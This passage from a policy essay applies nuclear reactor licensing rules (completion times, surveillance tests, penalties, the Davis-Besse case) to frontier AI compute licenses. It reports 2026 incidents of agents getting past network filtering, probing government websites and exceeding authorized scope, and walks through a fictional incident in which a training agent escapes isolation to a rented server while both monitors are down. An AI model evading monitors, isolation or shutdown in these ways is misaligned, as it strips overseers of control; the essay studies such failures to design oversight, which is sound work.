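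The first crew gains about seven hours over the original limit and the second gains 23 days. The back stop applies whenever the increase is below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ a year. The last row matters because a plant must take extra precautions, such as postponing other maintenance or speeding up the repair, if it expects the added risk to pass a tenth of the limit.

The method can lengthen a completion time but can't shorten one. For an increase of 10⁻³ a year the formula gives 3.65 days, but the crew may still use the original seven. This is a little awkward, because a calculation reliable enough to justify 30 days should also be a reason to doubt the seven-day limit. A separate maintenance rule does require the plant to manage the risk in the meantime.

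If conditions change during the outage, the added risk is the increase at each moment summed over time, which is how EPRI's *CRM Tutorial* (2026) defines cumulative risk. Suppose another failure on day 5 of the second outage raises the increase to 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year. The first five days used about 7 × 10⁻⁷ of the allowance. The remaining 9.3 × 10⁻⁶ lasts another 6.8 days, so the deadline moves from day 30 to about day 11.8. The crew must recalculate before a planned change. After an unplanned change, it must recalculate within 12 hours or the original completion time, whichever is shorter.

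Two further limits discourage heavy use of the extra time. A crew may not deliberately enter a state in which the core-damage rate exceeds 10⁻³ a year. The plant must also check periodically that running past the front stops adds less than 10⁻⁵ a year to that rate. If the first outage had a front stop of 72 hours, running on to 7.3 days would use about 59% of the yearly allowance, and doing so twice in a year would exceed the allowance.

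The licensee owns the model used to calculate its deadlines. The NRC's *Draft Model Safety Evaluation* describes a later revision that even lets a plant adopt a newly developed calculation method after peer review and a report to the agency, without waiting for approval. The NRC can tolerate this because the models are based on long records of equipment failures and have to meet published standards. An AI developer's estimate of its own risk has no such records or standards behind it, so a regulator shouldn't base the developer's deadlines on it.

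### When every train is lost

In 2012, the NRC approved a standard package for adding the method to licenses. The NRC suspended the package four years later because it applied calculated times even when every train of a system was out of service, a situation in which the existing specifications usually call for a prompt shutdown (NRC, *Issues with Technical Specifications Task Force Traveler TSTF-505, Revision 1*, 2016).

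One objection was that the package let a plant decide whether a system was working by the looser standard in its risk assessment, even where the accident analysis behind its license required more. A plant might have kept running with less emergency cooling flow than its accident analysis required.

The clearest example involves the two emergency diesel generators. When both are out of service, the standard specifications allow two hours before a shutdown must begin. People disagreed about whether the plant had then lost a safety function, because power from the grid might still be available. The disagreement hardly mattered while the choice was between one hour and two. But under the package, a crew could have chosen to take both generators out of service for up to 30 days if the estimated risk was low enough. A vague definition can go unresolved for years while the deadline is short, then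 cause trouble once the deadline is extended.

The industry largely conceded. The Technical Specifications Task Force's *Response to NRC Questions on TSTF-505-A*, a 2017 draft, lists more than 60 actions in the Westinghouse model that plants should leave out of their requests for now, mostly because they cover a complete loss of function. The draft would also delete an example that gave a crew one hour or a calculated time when two subsystems failed. The revised 2018 package forbids calculated times once a system can no longer do its job. The NRC had been willing to consider extensions of up to about 24 hours in such cases if someone did the supporting analysis. It still supported the general method because fewer forced shutdowns mean fewer disturbances to plants.

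The ban makes sense because a plant with no trains left depends entirely on the risk model being right that nothing will happen that week, whereas with one train left, a mistake in the model only removes some of the safety margin. The same reasoning applies to network isolation. A risk calculation might justify giving an operator extra time to repair one of two layers, but it should never extend the deadline when both have failed.

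### Departing from the limits lawfully

Sometimes following the specifications would be dangerous. Under section 50.54(x) of the NRC's regulations, a licensee may depart from its license in an emergency if the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety and the licensee can't immediately see a permitted action that would protect people equally well. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure first, and the plant must report it to the NRC within an hour.

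A notice of enforcement discretion covers less serious cases. Suppose a repair will take ten more hours but the completion time runs out in four. The licensee can ask the NRC staff, usually by telephone and then in writing, not to enforce the limit for a short period. The staff may agree if a shutdown would disturb the plant unnecessarily and the extra hours are safe. The notice doesn't change the license, and the NRC can still penalize the licensee for any mistake that led to the request.

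A compute license needs an emergency rule like the one for reactors, which lets staff depart from a license requirement when safety demands it. For example, a clause might require staff to cut every outside connection when one of those connections is the only quick way to stop an agent running on someone else's server. The exception should apply only when it is needed to protect people outside the company, so that nobody can use it to save a training run.

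Enforcement discretion is harder to justify for compute licenses. It exists for reactors largely because shutting one down carries its own risks, whereas stopping a training run mostly costs money.

### What remains after a training run stops

A 3,000-megawatt core gives off roughly 200 megawatts of decay heat just after shutdown and still more than 10 a day later, so the crew has to keep cooling it. A training run has no equivalent of decay heat. The software regularly saves a checkpoint, which contains the weights and the other information needed to resume the run. If it saves once an hour, even an abrupt stop loses at most an hour of work.

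The cost of stopping training is mainly idle equipment. If the owner of the $3 billion cluster in the ceiling example writes it off over five years, each idle day wastes about $1.6 million. That is a substantial commercial loss, but it gives no safety reason for a longer deadline. Completion times for training can therefore be much shorter than those for reactors.

Pausing the run doesn't stop a thief from using copied weights on other machines. It also leaves in place any accounts an agent has opened, programs it has started elsewhere and instructions it has passed to other agents. After July's attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took days to find everything it needed to stop. A compute license therefore needs to give "shut down" at least three meanings.

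| State | What the operator has done | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Paused | Saved the run and stopped updating the weights | Readable weights, open connections, deployed copies |
| Contained | Also locked the weights and closed outside connections | Copies and programs already outside |
| Recalled | Also stopped known copies and agents elsewhere | Copies that nobody has found |

An inspector can check the first two states at the facility. The third depends on cloud companies, customers and perhaps foreign governments, so no operator can promise to reach it by a deadline. The license can still give the operator a deadline for listing the known copies and asking their hosts to stop them.

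### Deadlines based on speed

Nobody can yet calculate the risk rate of a training run, but the reactor formula also works with quantities that people can measure. For a failed activity monitor, one version is

time allowed = permitted unmonitored compute ÷ cluster speed

With an allowance of 10²³ FLOP, the placeholder that separates large from small training in the mode table, and accelerators running at 40% of their peak speed, it gives these times:

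| Cluster | Time to reach 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 70 hours |
| 10,000 H100s | 7 hours |
| 100,000 H100s | 42 minutes |

A single fixed deadline would be either harsh for the smallest cluster or very generous to the largest. A regulator could still cap the time allowed, perhaps at seven days, so that a slow cluster doesn't run unmonitored for months.

For the theft of weights, the time allowed should depend on how long it takes to copy them, not on compute. A model with a trillion parameters stored at 16 bits each takes up 2 terabytes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy it in about 27 minutes, so a 24-hour deadline for repairing the access controls would be useless. If the facility's hardware limited outgoing traffic to 100 megabits per second, the same copy would take 44 hours, and a repair time of several hours might be reasonable. The operator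 could choose between a faster connection and a longer deadline.

These formulas measure how much computation could run during an outage, but not how harmful it would be. The regulator must still use judgment to set the allowance of 10²³ FLOP, but has to do so only once. Anyone can then calculate the deadline for a particular cluster.

### Stopping only the affected part

A reactor has one core, so its license treats shutdown as a single event. Plants with several processes have more flexible rules, two of which are in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). *§ 50.36 Technical specifications* covers fuel reprocessing as well as reactors, and *§ 76.87 Technical safety requirements* covers certain uranium enrichment plants.

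| | Reactor | Reprocessing plant | Enrichment plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety limit exceeded | Shut down the reactor | Take the stated corrective action or shut down the affected part (the whole process if required), unless that would further reduce the safety margin | Take the stated corrective action or shut down the affected part, unless that would increase the risk to the public or staff |
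| LCO not met | Shut down the reactor or take a permitted remedial action | Shut down that part of the operation or take a permitted remedial action | Same as for reprocessing |
| Restart after a safety-limit shutdown | The Commission must authorize it | The Commission must authorize it, even for one part | Section 76.87 requires a review and a record, but no authorization |

If a monitor fails on one cluster, there is little reason to cut off customers whose requests run on another. But the license has to define "affected part" by what the jobs share, since two clusters in separate buildings may depend on the same administrator account. A sensible default would be to treat every job as affected until the operator shows that the job doesn't rely on the failed safeguard.

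The "unless" clauses are worth copying too. Switching off a building might erase logs that investigators need, stop software monitoring a different cluster, or cut off a hospital from a model that runs there. Operators would be tempted to abuse the exception, because almost any stoppage inconveniences someone. An operator who relies on it should have to record what the greater danger was and tell the regulator within an hour.

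The reprocessing rule is the better template for restarts. A company that has exceeded a compute ceiling on one cluster shouldn't be able to authorize its own restart just because the rest of the site kept running.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies stopped some of their work several times in 2026, on terms they chose themselves. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describe two overlapping holds in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, describes another. Press Trust of India covered OpenAI's broader pause in September.

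| Pause | What came before it | Scope | Length | Who decided on restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | Two weeks | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, August | The same attack | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, August | Break-ins during its evaluations | External cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Anthropic |
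| OpenAI, September | An agent getting past network filtering on September 20 | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Open-ended | OpenAI |

Another OpenAI measure came closer to an LCO. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work on the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra wherever that work didn't meet strengthened controls. Staff could in principle check each project against the controls, and a project that met them could continue.

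The September pause is harder to interpret. OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. "With tool-use" might apply to all three activities or only to inference. If it applies to all three, training without tools could continue. The press took the statement to mean that OpenAI had stopped training its latest models, which may be right, but an inspector couldn't enforce the sentence as written. A reactor's action table would have avoided the ambiguity by numbering each required action separately.

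Reports also differ on what triggered the pause. Press Trust of India names the September 20 incident, after which OpenAI stopped the affected run. The Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) links the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. If the Associated Press account is correct, weeks passed between the trigger and the pause.

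OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. That is a reasonable statement for a company, but it doesn't identify the safeguards or a test they must pass. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a restart by October 7. In late September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

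Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were missing. The pledge appeared in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links safeguards to the capabilities of its models, but not in Version 3.0, effective February 24. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe.

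The argument has some force against a promise made by one company, but much less against a license, which would bind all the companies in a country at once, though not foreign competitors. Anthropic's pause in August also shows that a company may stop some work without having pledged to. But Anthropic chose which work to stop and for how long, and it did so when rivals were also under pressure to slow down, whereas a license has to work even when no other company is pausing.

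### An invented incident, hour by hour

Suppose a developer is training a trillion-parameter model on 100,000 H100s, under a license that allows up to 10²⁶ FLOP. Part of the run uses reinforcement learning with agents that can operate software. Two monitors record what the agents do, and two layers of isolation keep the agents off the internet. The facility also serves customers from a separate cluster. This example is fictional, and all its time limits are assumptions.

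| Condition | Required action | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A. One monitor inoperable | A.1 Verify that the other covers every job | 1 hour (assumed) |
| | AND A.2 Restore the monitor | 24 hours (assumed) |
| B. Both monitors inoperable | B.1 Save and pause every job they cover | 30 minutes (assumed) |
| | AND B.2 Test both isolation layers | 1 hour (assumed) |
| C. Both isolation layers inoperable, OR evidence of an escape | C.1 Pause every job behind them | Immediately (assumed) |
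| | AND C.2 Lock the weights and close all outside connections | 15 minutes (assumed) |
| | AND C.3 Notify the regulator | 1 hour (assumed) |
| | AND C.4 List everything the jobs started outside and ask its hosts to stop it | 4 hours (assumed) |

The repair time in A.2 starts at the time stamp of the failure, and the other times start when the shift supervisor learns of the condition. After Condition C, only the regulator can authorize a restart.

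The run began at midnight on day 1. This is day 12.

| Time | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | The first monitor stops recording | A.2 due at 02:10 on day 13 (assumed) |
| 02:40 | An alert reaches the supervisor, who declares the monitor inoperable | A.1 due at 03:40 (assumed) |
| 03:05 | The supervisor verifies that the second monitor covers every job | A.1 met |
| 06:00 | Engineers find that the first monitor's storage is full and begin to clear it | A.2 still running (assumed) |
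| 09:20 | The second monitor fails and alerts the supervisor at once; it used the same storage | B.1 due at 09:50, B.2 at 10:20 (both assumed) |
| 09:35 | The software has saved and paused the run, and a power meter confirms it | B.1 met |
| 10:05 | A test connection from inside the training environment reaches the internet | B.2 met; C.2 due at 10:20, C.3 at 11:05, C.4 at 14:05 (all assumed) |
| 10:12 | A log kept outside the cluster shows that an agent reached a rented server at 09:27 | No new deadline |
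| 10:18 | Staff lock the weights and close every outside connection but one | C.2 only partly met |
| 10:25 | The customer cluster passes its own isolation test and keeps running | None |
| 10:40 | Staff use the open connection to stop a program the agent left on the server, then close it | C.2 met 20 minutes late (assumed limit) |
| 11:00 | The supervisor reports the escape and the late closure | C.3 met |
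| 13:30 | Staff finish the list, and the server's owner confirms that nothing else is running | C.4 met |
| 22:00 | Both monitors work, on separate storage, and both isolation layers pass their tests | Restart awaits authorization |

The run had used about 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP when it paused, well below its ceiling. Between 09:20 and 09:35, it did 3.6 × 10²² FLOP without a working monitor. If the license had allowed 24 hours to repair both monitors, the run could have done 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP unmonitored, with the isolation open throughout.

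Condition C required all jobs to pause immediately, but the training run had already been paused for half an hour, so the useful actions were locking the weights and dealing with the rented server. The supervisor kept one connection open past the assumed 15-minute limit, which would be lawful only under an emergency rule like section 50.54(x). The server's owner hadn't answered the telephone, and no permitted action would have stopped the program as quickly. If the owner had answered, the supervisor would have had to close the connection on time.

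Staff also have to find out whether the weights left the cluster. The monitors missed 15 minutes, but a switch outside the cluster has counted only 3 gigabytes leaving since the run began. The weights take up 2 terabytes, so a full copy can't have left by that route. The agent could still have sent passwords or part of the training data.

The license could base its written report on the NRC's model specifications, which require a report within 14 days when certain instruments for monitoring an accident stay out of service. That report must give the cause, the alternative method of monitoring and the schedule for repairs. The developer might get the same 14 days (an assumed figure), but it would probably report sooner because the cluster is losing $1.6 million a day.

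Condition A is the weakest clause. The supervisor complied with it fully, yet the second monitor was already heading for the same failure. When a plant uses a calculated completion time after an unexpected failure, the NRC requires it to allow for the chance that the same cause will disable the redundant equipment, unless the plant has already finished checking for a shared cause. If A.1 had required that check within the same hour (assumed), the supervisor would have learned about the storage by 03:40, almost six hours before the agent reached the internet.

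## Checking compliance and enforcing the limits

A repair deadline at a reactor usually starts when someone finds the fault, so a fault that nobody finds can last indefinitely. Reactor licenses reduce this risk by requiring operators to test equipment on a schedule. The NRC also inspects plants, requires operators to report certain failures, and penalizes violations. A compute licensing system would need equivalents of all these, and a way to find large clusters whose owners never applied for a license.

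### Scheduled tests

Each LCO in the NRC's Westinghouse model has its own surveillance requirements. For the control rods, the crew checks alignment every 12 hours. Every 92 days it also moves each rod at least 10 steps, except those fully inserted, to show that the rods aren't stuck. Before restarting the chain reaction after the reactor's lid has been removed, the crew must show that each rod drops within 2.2 seconds. For most surveillance requirements, a plant can adopt the suggested interval or set its own under a program for controlling test frequencies.

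If equipment fails a test, the plant does not meet the LCO, and the crew must enter the matching condition. Failing to perform a test on time also counts as failing to meet the LCO, but the rules allow some leeway in two ways.

A crew may wait up to 1.25 times the stated interval after the previous test before repeating it. A test due every 72 hours is therefore late only after 90 hours, and one due every 92 days is late only after 115 days. The rule doesn't limit how often a crew may use the extension. A plant that always used it would perform a 31-day test about nine times a year instead of twelve. The extension doesn't apply to tests that the specifications require only once.

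A crew that discovers it has missed a test may also delay declaring the LCO unmet for 24 hours or one full test interval, whichever is longer, while it performs the test. The crew may do this only if it can reasonably expect the equipment to pass, and the plant must evaluate the risk of any delay beyond 24 hours. If the equipment fails the test or the time runs out, the crew must declare the LCO unmet immediately. For a calibration due every 18 months, the delay could in principle be another 18 months. That is tolerable for equipment with a long record of passing, because a late test is weak evidence that the equipment is broken.

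The tests for an LCO must also be up to date before the plant enters a mode in which that LCO applies, unless the delay allowed for a missed test covers them. A compute license could similarly bar a developer from starting a large training run until the isolation layers and shutdown control have passed their tests.

A note on a test may excuse the crew from performing it in a certain mode, or it may excuse the plant from meeting the test's requirements in that mode. A plant excused only from performing the test still fails the LCO if the crew learns that the equipment is broken. A license might likewise excuse a developer from testing its shutdown control during a delicate stage of training, but it should still require the control to work.

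The reactor allowances are too generous for network isolation. With a connection test due every 24 hours, staff could leave 30 hours between tests, then have another 24 hours after noticing that they had missed one. If isolation fails silently at a random moment, it stays broken for half the test interval on average, which is 12 hours with a daily test and 30 minutes with an hourly one. A connection test is quick and doesn't interrupt training, so there is little reason to make it rare. These intervals are placeholders:

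| Safeguard | Test | Interval | Delay for a missed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Try to reach unapproved addresses from inside a job | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Activity monitoring | Plant a harmless event and time the response | 24 hours | 4 hours |
| Shutdown control | Stop a test job and confirm it with a power meter | 7 days | 24 hours |
| Compute counter | Run a job of known size | 31 days | 24 hours |

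Unlike a reactor pump, a company can prepare for its test, so an inspector should choose the time of some tests without telling the company in advance.

### When a failure becomes a violation

Section 50.36, in the eCFR, allows remedial action as an alternative to shutdown, so an operator who enters a condition and completes its actions in time has complied with the license, even though something was broken. The violation begins when the time runs out and the operator doesn't take the next required action. The table applies this to the earlier example, in which the crew has seven days to repair a pump and, if it isn't fixed by then, six hours to reach Mode 3. It assumes the other pump works.

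| What happens | Lawful? | Report to the NRC |
|---|---|---|
| The crew repairs the pump on day 6 | Yes | None for this failure alone |
| The crew misses day 7 and shuts the reactor down on time | Yes | A call within 4 hours of starting the shutdown and a written report within 60 days |
| The reactor is still at full power on day 8 | No | A written report within 60 days |
| The crew departs from the specifications in an emergency, as section 50.54(x) allows | Yes | A call within 1 hour and a written report within 60 days |

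The eCFR's *§ 50.72 Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* sets the deadlines for calls to the regulator. An operator has eight hours to report that a main safety barrier is seriously degraded, or that a problem could have stopped a system from performing certain safety functions. While the event continues, the operator must immediately report any worsening and any plant behavior that the staff don't understand. A similar duty would suit AI incidents, because staff may see an agent do something odd days before they can explain it.

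The eCFR's *§ 50.73 Licensee event report system* requires each written report to describe the sequence of events, the cause of each failure if known, how the staff discovered it, and any similar earlier events at the plant. If a safety train failed, the report must estimate the time from discovery until the train returned to service. Operators must also report a single cause that disables two independent channels of a system with certain safety functions. An equivalent rule for compute licenses would cover the storage fault that stopped both monitors in the invented training incident. Operators don't have to report a late test if the equipment then passes it.

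Reports of lawful shutdowns help the regulator learn which equipment fails and how often. An AI regulator has almost no such record yet.

These duties may shrink. In *Proposed Rule*, a 2024 paper, NRC staff asked the Commission to propose dropping non-emergency reports that are unimportant to safety, need no prompt response, or duplicate other tracking. Section 50.72 had not changed in response by July 9, 2026. The broader package the NRC proposed that month would also update requirements for operating plants.

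### Inspectors and graded penalties

The NRC stations two resident inspectors at every operating plant and sends specialist teams to inspect particular subjects. On March 25, 2026, the Commission voted to reduce inspections, though the resident inspectors will stay. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) puts the cut in baseline inspection hours at 38%, which includes changes from 2025 and security changes that were then still proposed.

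The specialist inspections change most, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). NRC staff proposed a single annual engineering inspection, which would have cut the yearly hours from 280 to 175. The Commission approved the inspection but will hold it only every three years, which averages about 58 hours a year if each one still takes 175 hours. The team that examines how a plant finds and fixes its own problems will shrink from four members to two and visit every three years instead of every two. Inspectors will also document fewer findings of very low safety significance.

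The NRC argues that plants have performed better since the current system began in 2000, and that several costly inspections seldom found anything. That is a good reason to cut those inspections, but a weaker reason to shrink the review of how plants fix problems, because inspectors made more findings under that procedure than under any other. An AI regulator would have no such record, so it should start with frequent inspections and cut them once it has evidence that they aren't needed.

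The NRC grades what its inspectors find in two ways. It rates most findings by color according to their safety significance, which ranges from very low to high. White means low to moderate significance, and red means high. A red finding leads to more inspection, but usually not to a fine unless there were actual consequences. Willful violations and false information instead receive a severity level from I, the most serious, to IV.

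In 2000 the NRC's base penalty was $110,000 for a Level I violation and $88,000 for Level II. The NRC adjusts this penalty based on whether the company found the problem itself and whether it corrected the problem well. A company that earns credit for neither would normally pay double, but the law limited the penalty to $110,000 per violation per day. These adjustments give companies some reason to look for their own mistakes. In early 2026 the NRC strengthened that incentive by no longer counting white findings that a plant identifies itself toward placing the plant under stricter oversight.

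Regulators can also run out of time to impose a penalty. In one case involving a request to amend technical specifications, the base penalty for a Level III problem was $55,000, but the NRC did not consider a fine because more than five years had passed since the violations. An AI regulator that relies on occasional audits could likewise discover violations too late to fine the violator.

### Davis-Besse

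The license of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio contained an unambiguous limit. In Modes 1 through 4, it permitted "No PRESSURE BOUNDARY LEAKAGE", as quoted in FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company's *Reply to Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties*. This meant that no coolant could leak through the metal or welds that contain it. The license treated other leaks, such as those past a valve seal, separately.

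The coolant contains boric acid, which leaves a crust when leaked water dries. According to the NRC's *EA-05-071* (2005), its penalty letter to the company, large deposits had built up on the reactor vessel's lid by the time the plant shut down for refueling in the spring of 2000. Staff closed at least three reports about deposits without finding their cause. They cleaned and inspected only part of the lid, but records stated that they had removed the deposits and inspected the whole lid. The plant restarted on May 18.

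In August 2001, after some plants reported cracks in the nozzles through which control rods enter the reactor vessel, the NRC asked operators how they had checked for such cracks. An operator that didn't plan to inspect by December 31 had to justify running beyond that date. FirstEnergy sent five letters arguing that its past inspections were adequate, according to the Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). The NRC accepted the argument and let the company's plant run until a planned shutdown in February 2002. Workers then found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the vessel's lid, where coolant leaking through a cracked nozzle had corroded the steel.

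Under the NRC's current Westinghouse model, a crew that finds a leak of this kind has four hours to isolate it and, if it can't, six more to reach Mode 3. Davis-Besse ran for about 640 days with such a leak. The NRC concluded that the company knew of deposits that other kinds of leak could not explain on their own, so it had the evidence it needed to declare the limit unmet, but nobody did. A deadline that starts with the operator's decision is weak because the operator may not make that decision, even when it has the evidence. When the NRC set penalties, it dated the violation from the restart in May 2000 instead of from the discovery of the cavity.

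The plant had missed a required check before, under an earlier operator. The NRC's *EA-96-122* (1996) concerns a requirement to test one line of an emergency injection system, which the plant had not met since 1990.

| Penalty | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| NRC, 2005 | $5 million | Running with the leak, which the NRC treated as not willful |
| NRC, 2005 | $450,000 | Four willful violations, involving false or incomplete information and failures to clean, inspect and correct |
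| Justice Department, 2006 | $28 million | False statements to the NRC |

The $5.45 million total was the largest single fine the NRC had ever proposed, according to its *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations* (2005). The additional $28 million was part of an agreement to defer prosecution and included $4.3 million for community projects. The company could not pass either fine on to its electricity customers, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006). Two former employees and a former contractor also faced criminal charges.

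The NRC could have fined the company up to about $75 million for the leak, based on $110,000 a day for the first 169 days and $120,000 a day for the other 471. It chose less than 7% of that, saying that it aimed to deter rather than punish and that the company had already lost heavily from the long outage. The NRC did not let the plant restart until March 2004, when it was satisfied that the plant had met a list of commitments. The NRC's *EA-03-214* shows that the restart also came with a formal order and continued extra oversight.

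A compute license that copied those daily maximums would deter very little. Leaving the $3 billion cluster idle costs about $1.6 million a day. A company that kept training for ten days past a repair deadline would avoid $16 million in idle costs and risk a fine of $1.2 million. If *G* is what a company gains from a breach and *p* is the chance that the regulator finds out, the fine must exceed *G*/*p* to make the breach unprofitable on average. With an even chance of discovery, the fine in this example would have to exceed $32 million. Requiring the regulator's approval to restart may deter more than a fine, because every day of waiting costs the company another $1.6 million.

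The leak limit would count as precise by most standards, but it failed because the regulator relied on the operator's account of a surface that someone else could have inspected.

### What an inspector could use at a computing facility

An inspector can't tell by looking at an accelerator which model it is training. The main methods for finding out are at very different stages of development.

| Means | What it can show | Main weakness | Stage |
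|---|---|---|---|
| Job records and compute counters | Which jobs ran and how many operations they used | The operator keeps them and could alter them | In use, though mostly for the operator's own purposes |
| Power meters and chip sensors | Whether the accelerators are busy, and probably whether they are training | Classifiers make errors, and operators can disguise work | Instruments exist; their use for enforcement is research |
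| Inspectors on site | Whether the machines, settings and records agree | They need access and expertise | Normal at reactors; mostly pledges and proposals for AI |
| Reruns of declared work | Whether a recorded stretch of training really happened | They need the code, data and saved weights | Design |
| On-chip licenses | Whether the chips stay within an approved amount of work | The owner may tamper with the chip | Design |

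Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven rely on inspectors on site and six include short-notice inspections. Only three include reruns, and three include on-chip licenses.

An on-chip license would put part of the enforcement into the accelerator. In one version, the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would check for a digitally signed file from the regulator permitting a stated number of operations. The firmware would count them down, then slow the chip until the operator supplied a new file. James Petrie, who published a design in 2024, calls the idea offline licensing because the chip would not need a connection to the regulator. Koopmanschap and Barten think its main benefit is reducing the work left to inspectors.

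The shorter each license is, the less computing a cluster can do after the regulator stops renewing it. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed does about 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. If the regulator stopped renewing weekly licenses for 100,000 of them, the cluster could still do up to 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly a quarter of a 10²⁶ ceiling. Daily licenses would reduce that to 3.4 × 10²⁴. Even daily on-chip licenses couldn't replace a shutdown control after an escape.

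A chip's count of operations also doesn't show which model they belong to. The chip could enforce a limit on a whole facility or on the speed of its chips, but a limit on one model would still depend on job records. Older chips may lack the security features that such a license needs. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that instruments outside the chip might cover these older chips, but say it is an open question whether the instruments would work in every case.

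An inspector checks the records by rerunning part of the training. The developer saves the weights at regular points during training. The inspector picks a stretch between two of these points, repeats the computation with the declared code and data, and compares the result with the saved weights. Small differences are normal, since chips can round the same calculation differently, so the license would have to state how close the match must be.

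The inspector doesn't have to repeat the whole run. If a share *f* of the stretches is false and the inspector reruns *n* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a developer falsified 5% of the stretches, a regulator would have a 64% chance of catching it with 20 reruns and about a 95% chance with 60. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP divided into 1,000 equal stretches, 60 reruns would require 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They would take less than two days on the full cluster, but about 175 days on a separate cluster of 1,000 H100s. The regulator would need substantial computing power of its own, or would have to use the licensee's machines under supervision.

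A successful rerun shows that the declared work took place, but not that the cluster did nothing else. To check for undeclared work, the inspector has to compare the declared jobs with everything the accelerators could have done in the same period. If a cluster could do 10²⁶ FLOP in a month and the declared jobs account for 90% of that, up to 10²⁵ FLOP remains unexplained.

Koopmanschap and Barten think licensed sites are controllable because, as a last resort, someone can cut the power to the whole building. They assume that the switch works and that someone has the authority to use it.

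### Sites without a license

In their July 2026 taxonomy, Koopmanschap and Barten ask which forms of control would survive if better algorithms forced a regulator to lower its thresholds. They conclude that licensed sites could still be checked, because inspectors monitor every chip there regardless of how many a developer needs, though the cost would rise as more companies came under the rules. New chips would also remain fairly easy to track, because TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and only three companies make the fast memory they need.

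Existing chips at undeclared sites are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a catalog by the research organization Epoch AI that identified facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch looked only for large sites that it could verify from public sources, so the other 85% are not necessarily hidden. It traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mix of small and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

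Satellites can reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. A site of that size can fit in a building of 2,000 square meters but may need an array of cooling towers, which only 3% of small and mid-size US commercial buildings have. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. Small sites are also hard to identify from power records, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much electricity as the container.

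The figure of 10 megawatts comes from a single study. Its classifier found every data center above that size in its sample and missed all of those below it, though there were only four. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the figure is for data centers that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the largest would be hard to conceal.

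How much this matters depends on the ceiling. The table shows how long a hidden site running at 40% of its chips' peak speed would take to reach each of three possible ceilings.

| Hidden site | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 100 H100s | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years |

A site small enough to look like a supermarket is hardly worth looking for if the ceiling is 10²⁶, but it could break a ceiling of 10²⁴ in a month. A regulator that expects to lower its ceiling should therefore record where chips go now, before it needs to find sites that small. It could require sellers to deliver accelerators only to registered facilities. Five of the eight proposals also protect whistleblowers, who may be the best source on a site that looks like its neighbors in satellite images.

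The taxonomy covers only technical feasibility. It leaves out the legal and commercial obstacles to inspection and what should happen after someone finds a violation, where the NRC's penalties and restart conditions would be relevant.

### Present powers and promises

No government yet enforces a compute license of this kind, but several arrangements could supply parts of one. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission could fine a provider that failed to report a model above 10²⁵ FLOP or gave a false estimate of its compute. For a company with a global turnover of €20 billion, the 3% fine that the Commission has been able to impose since August would be €600 million, far more than the gain from ten extra days of training. But the Act sets no ceiling for the Commission to enforce, and the Commission could penalize a company whose monitor was broken for a week only if that also breached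 one of the Act's duties.

Audits in Illinois are due to begin in 2028. An auditor can compare a company's records with its obligations and might catch false inspection records like those kept at Davis-Besse. But an audit reviews past work, so it can't enforce a one-hour deadline in real time.

On September 29, six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so an auditor could report that a company had broken its own rules, but the accord provides no legal basis for a fine or an order to stop. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, and on October 4 he chose Jay Clayton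 to head a "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026), but that appointment doesn't make the accord binding.

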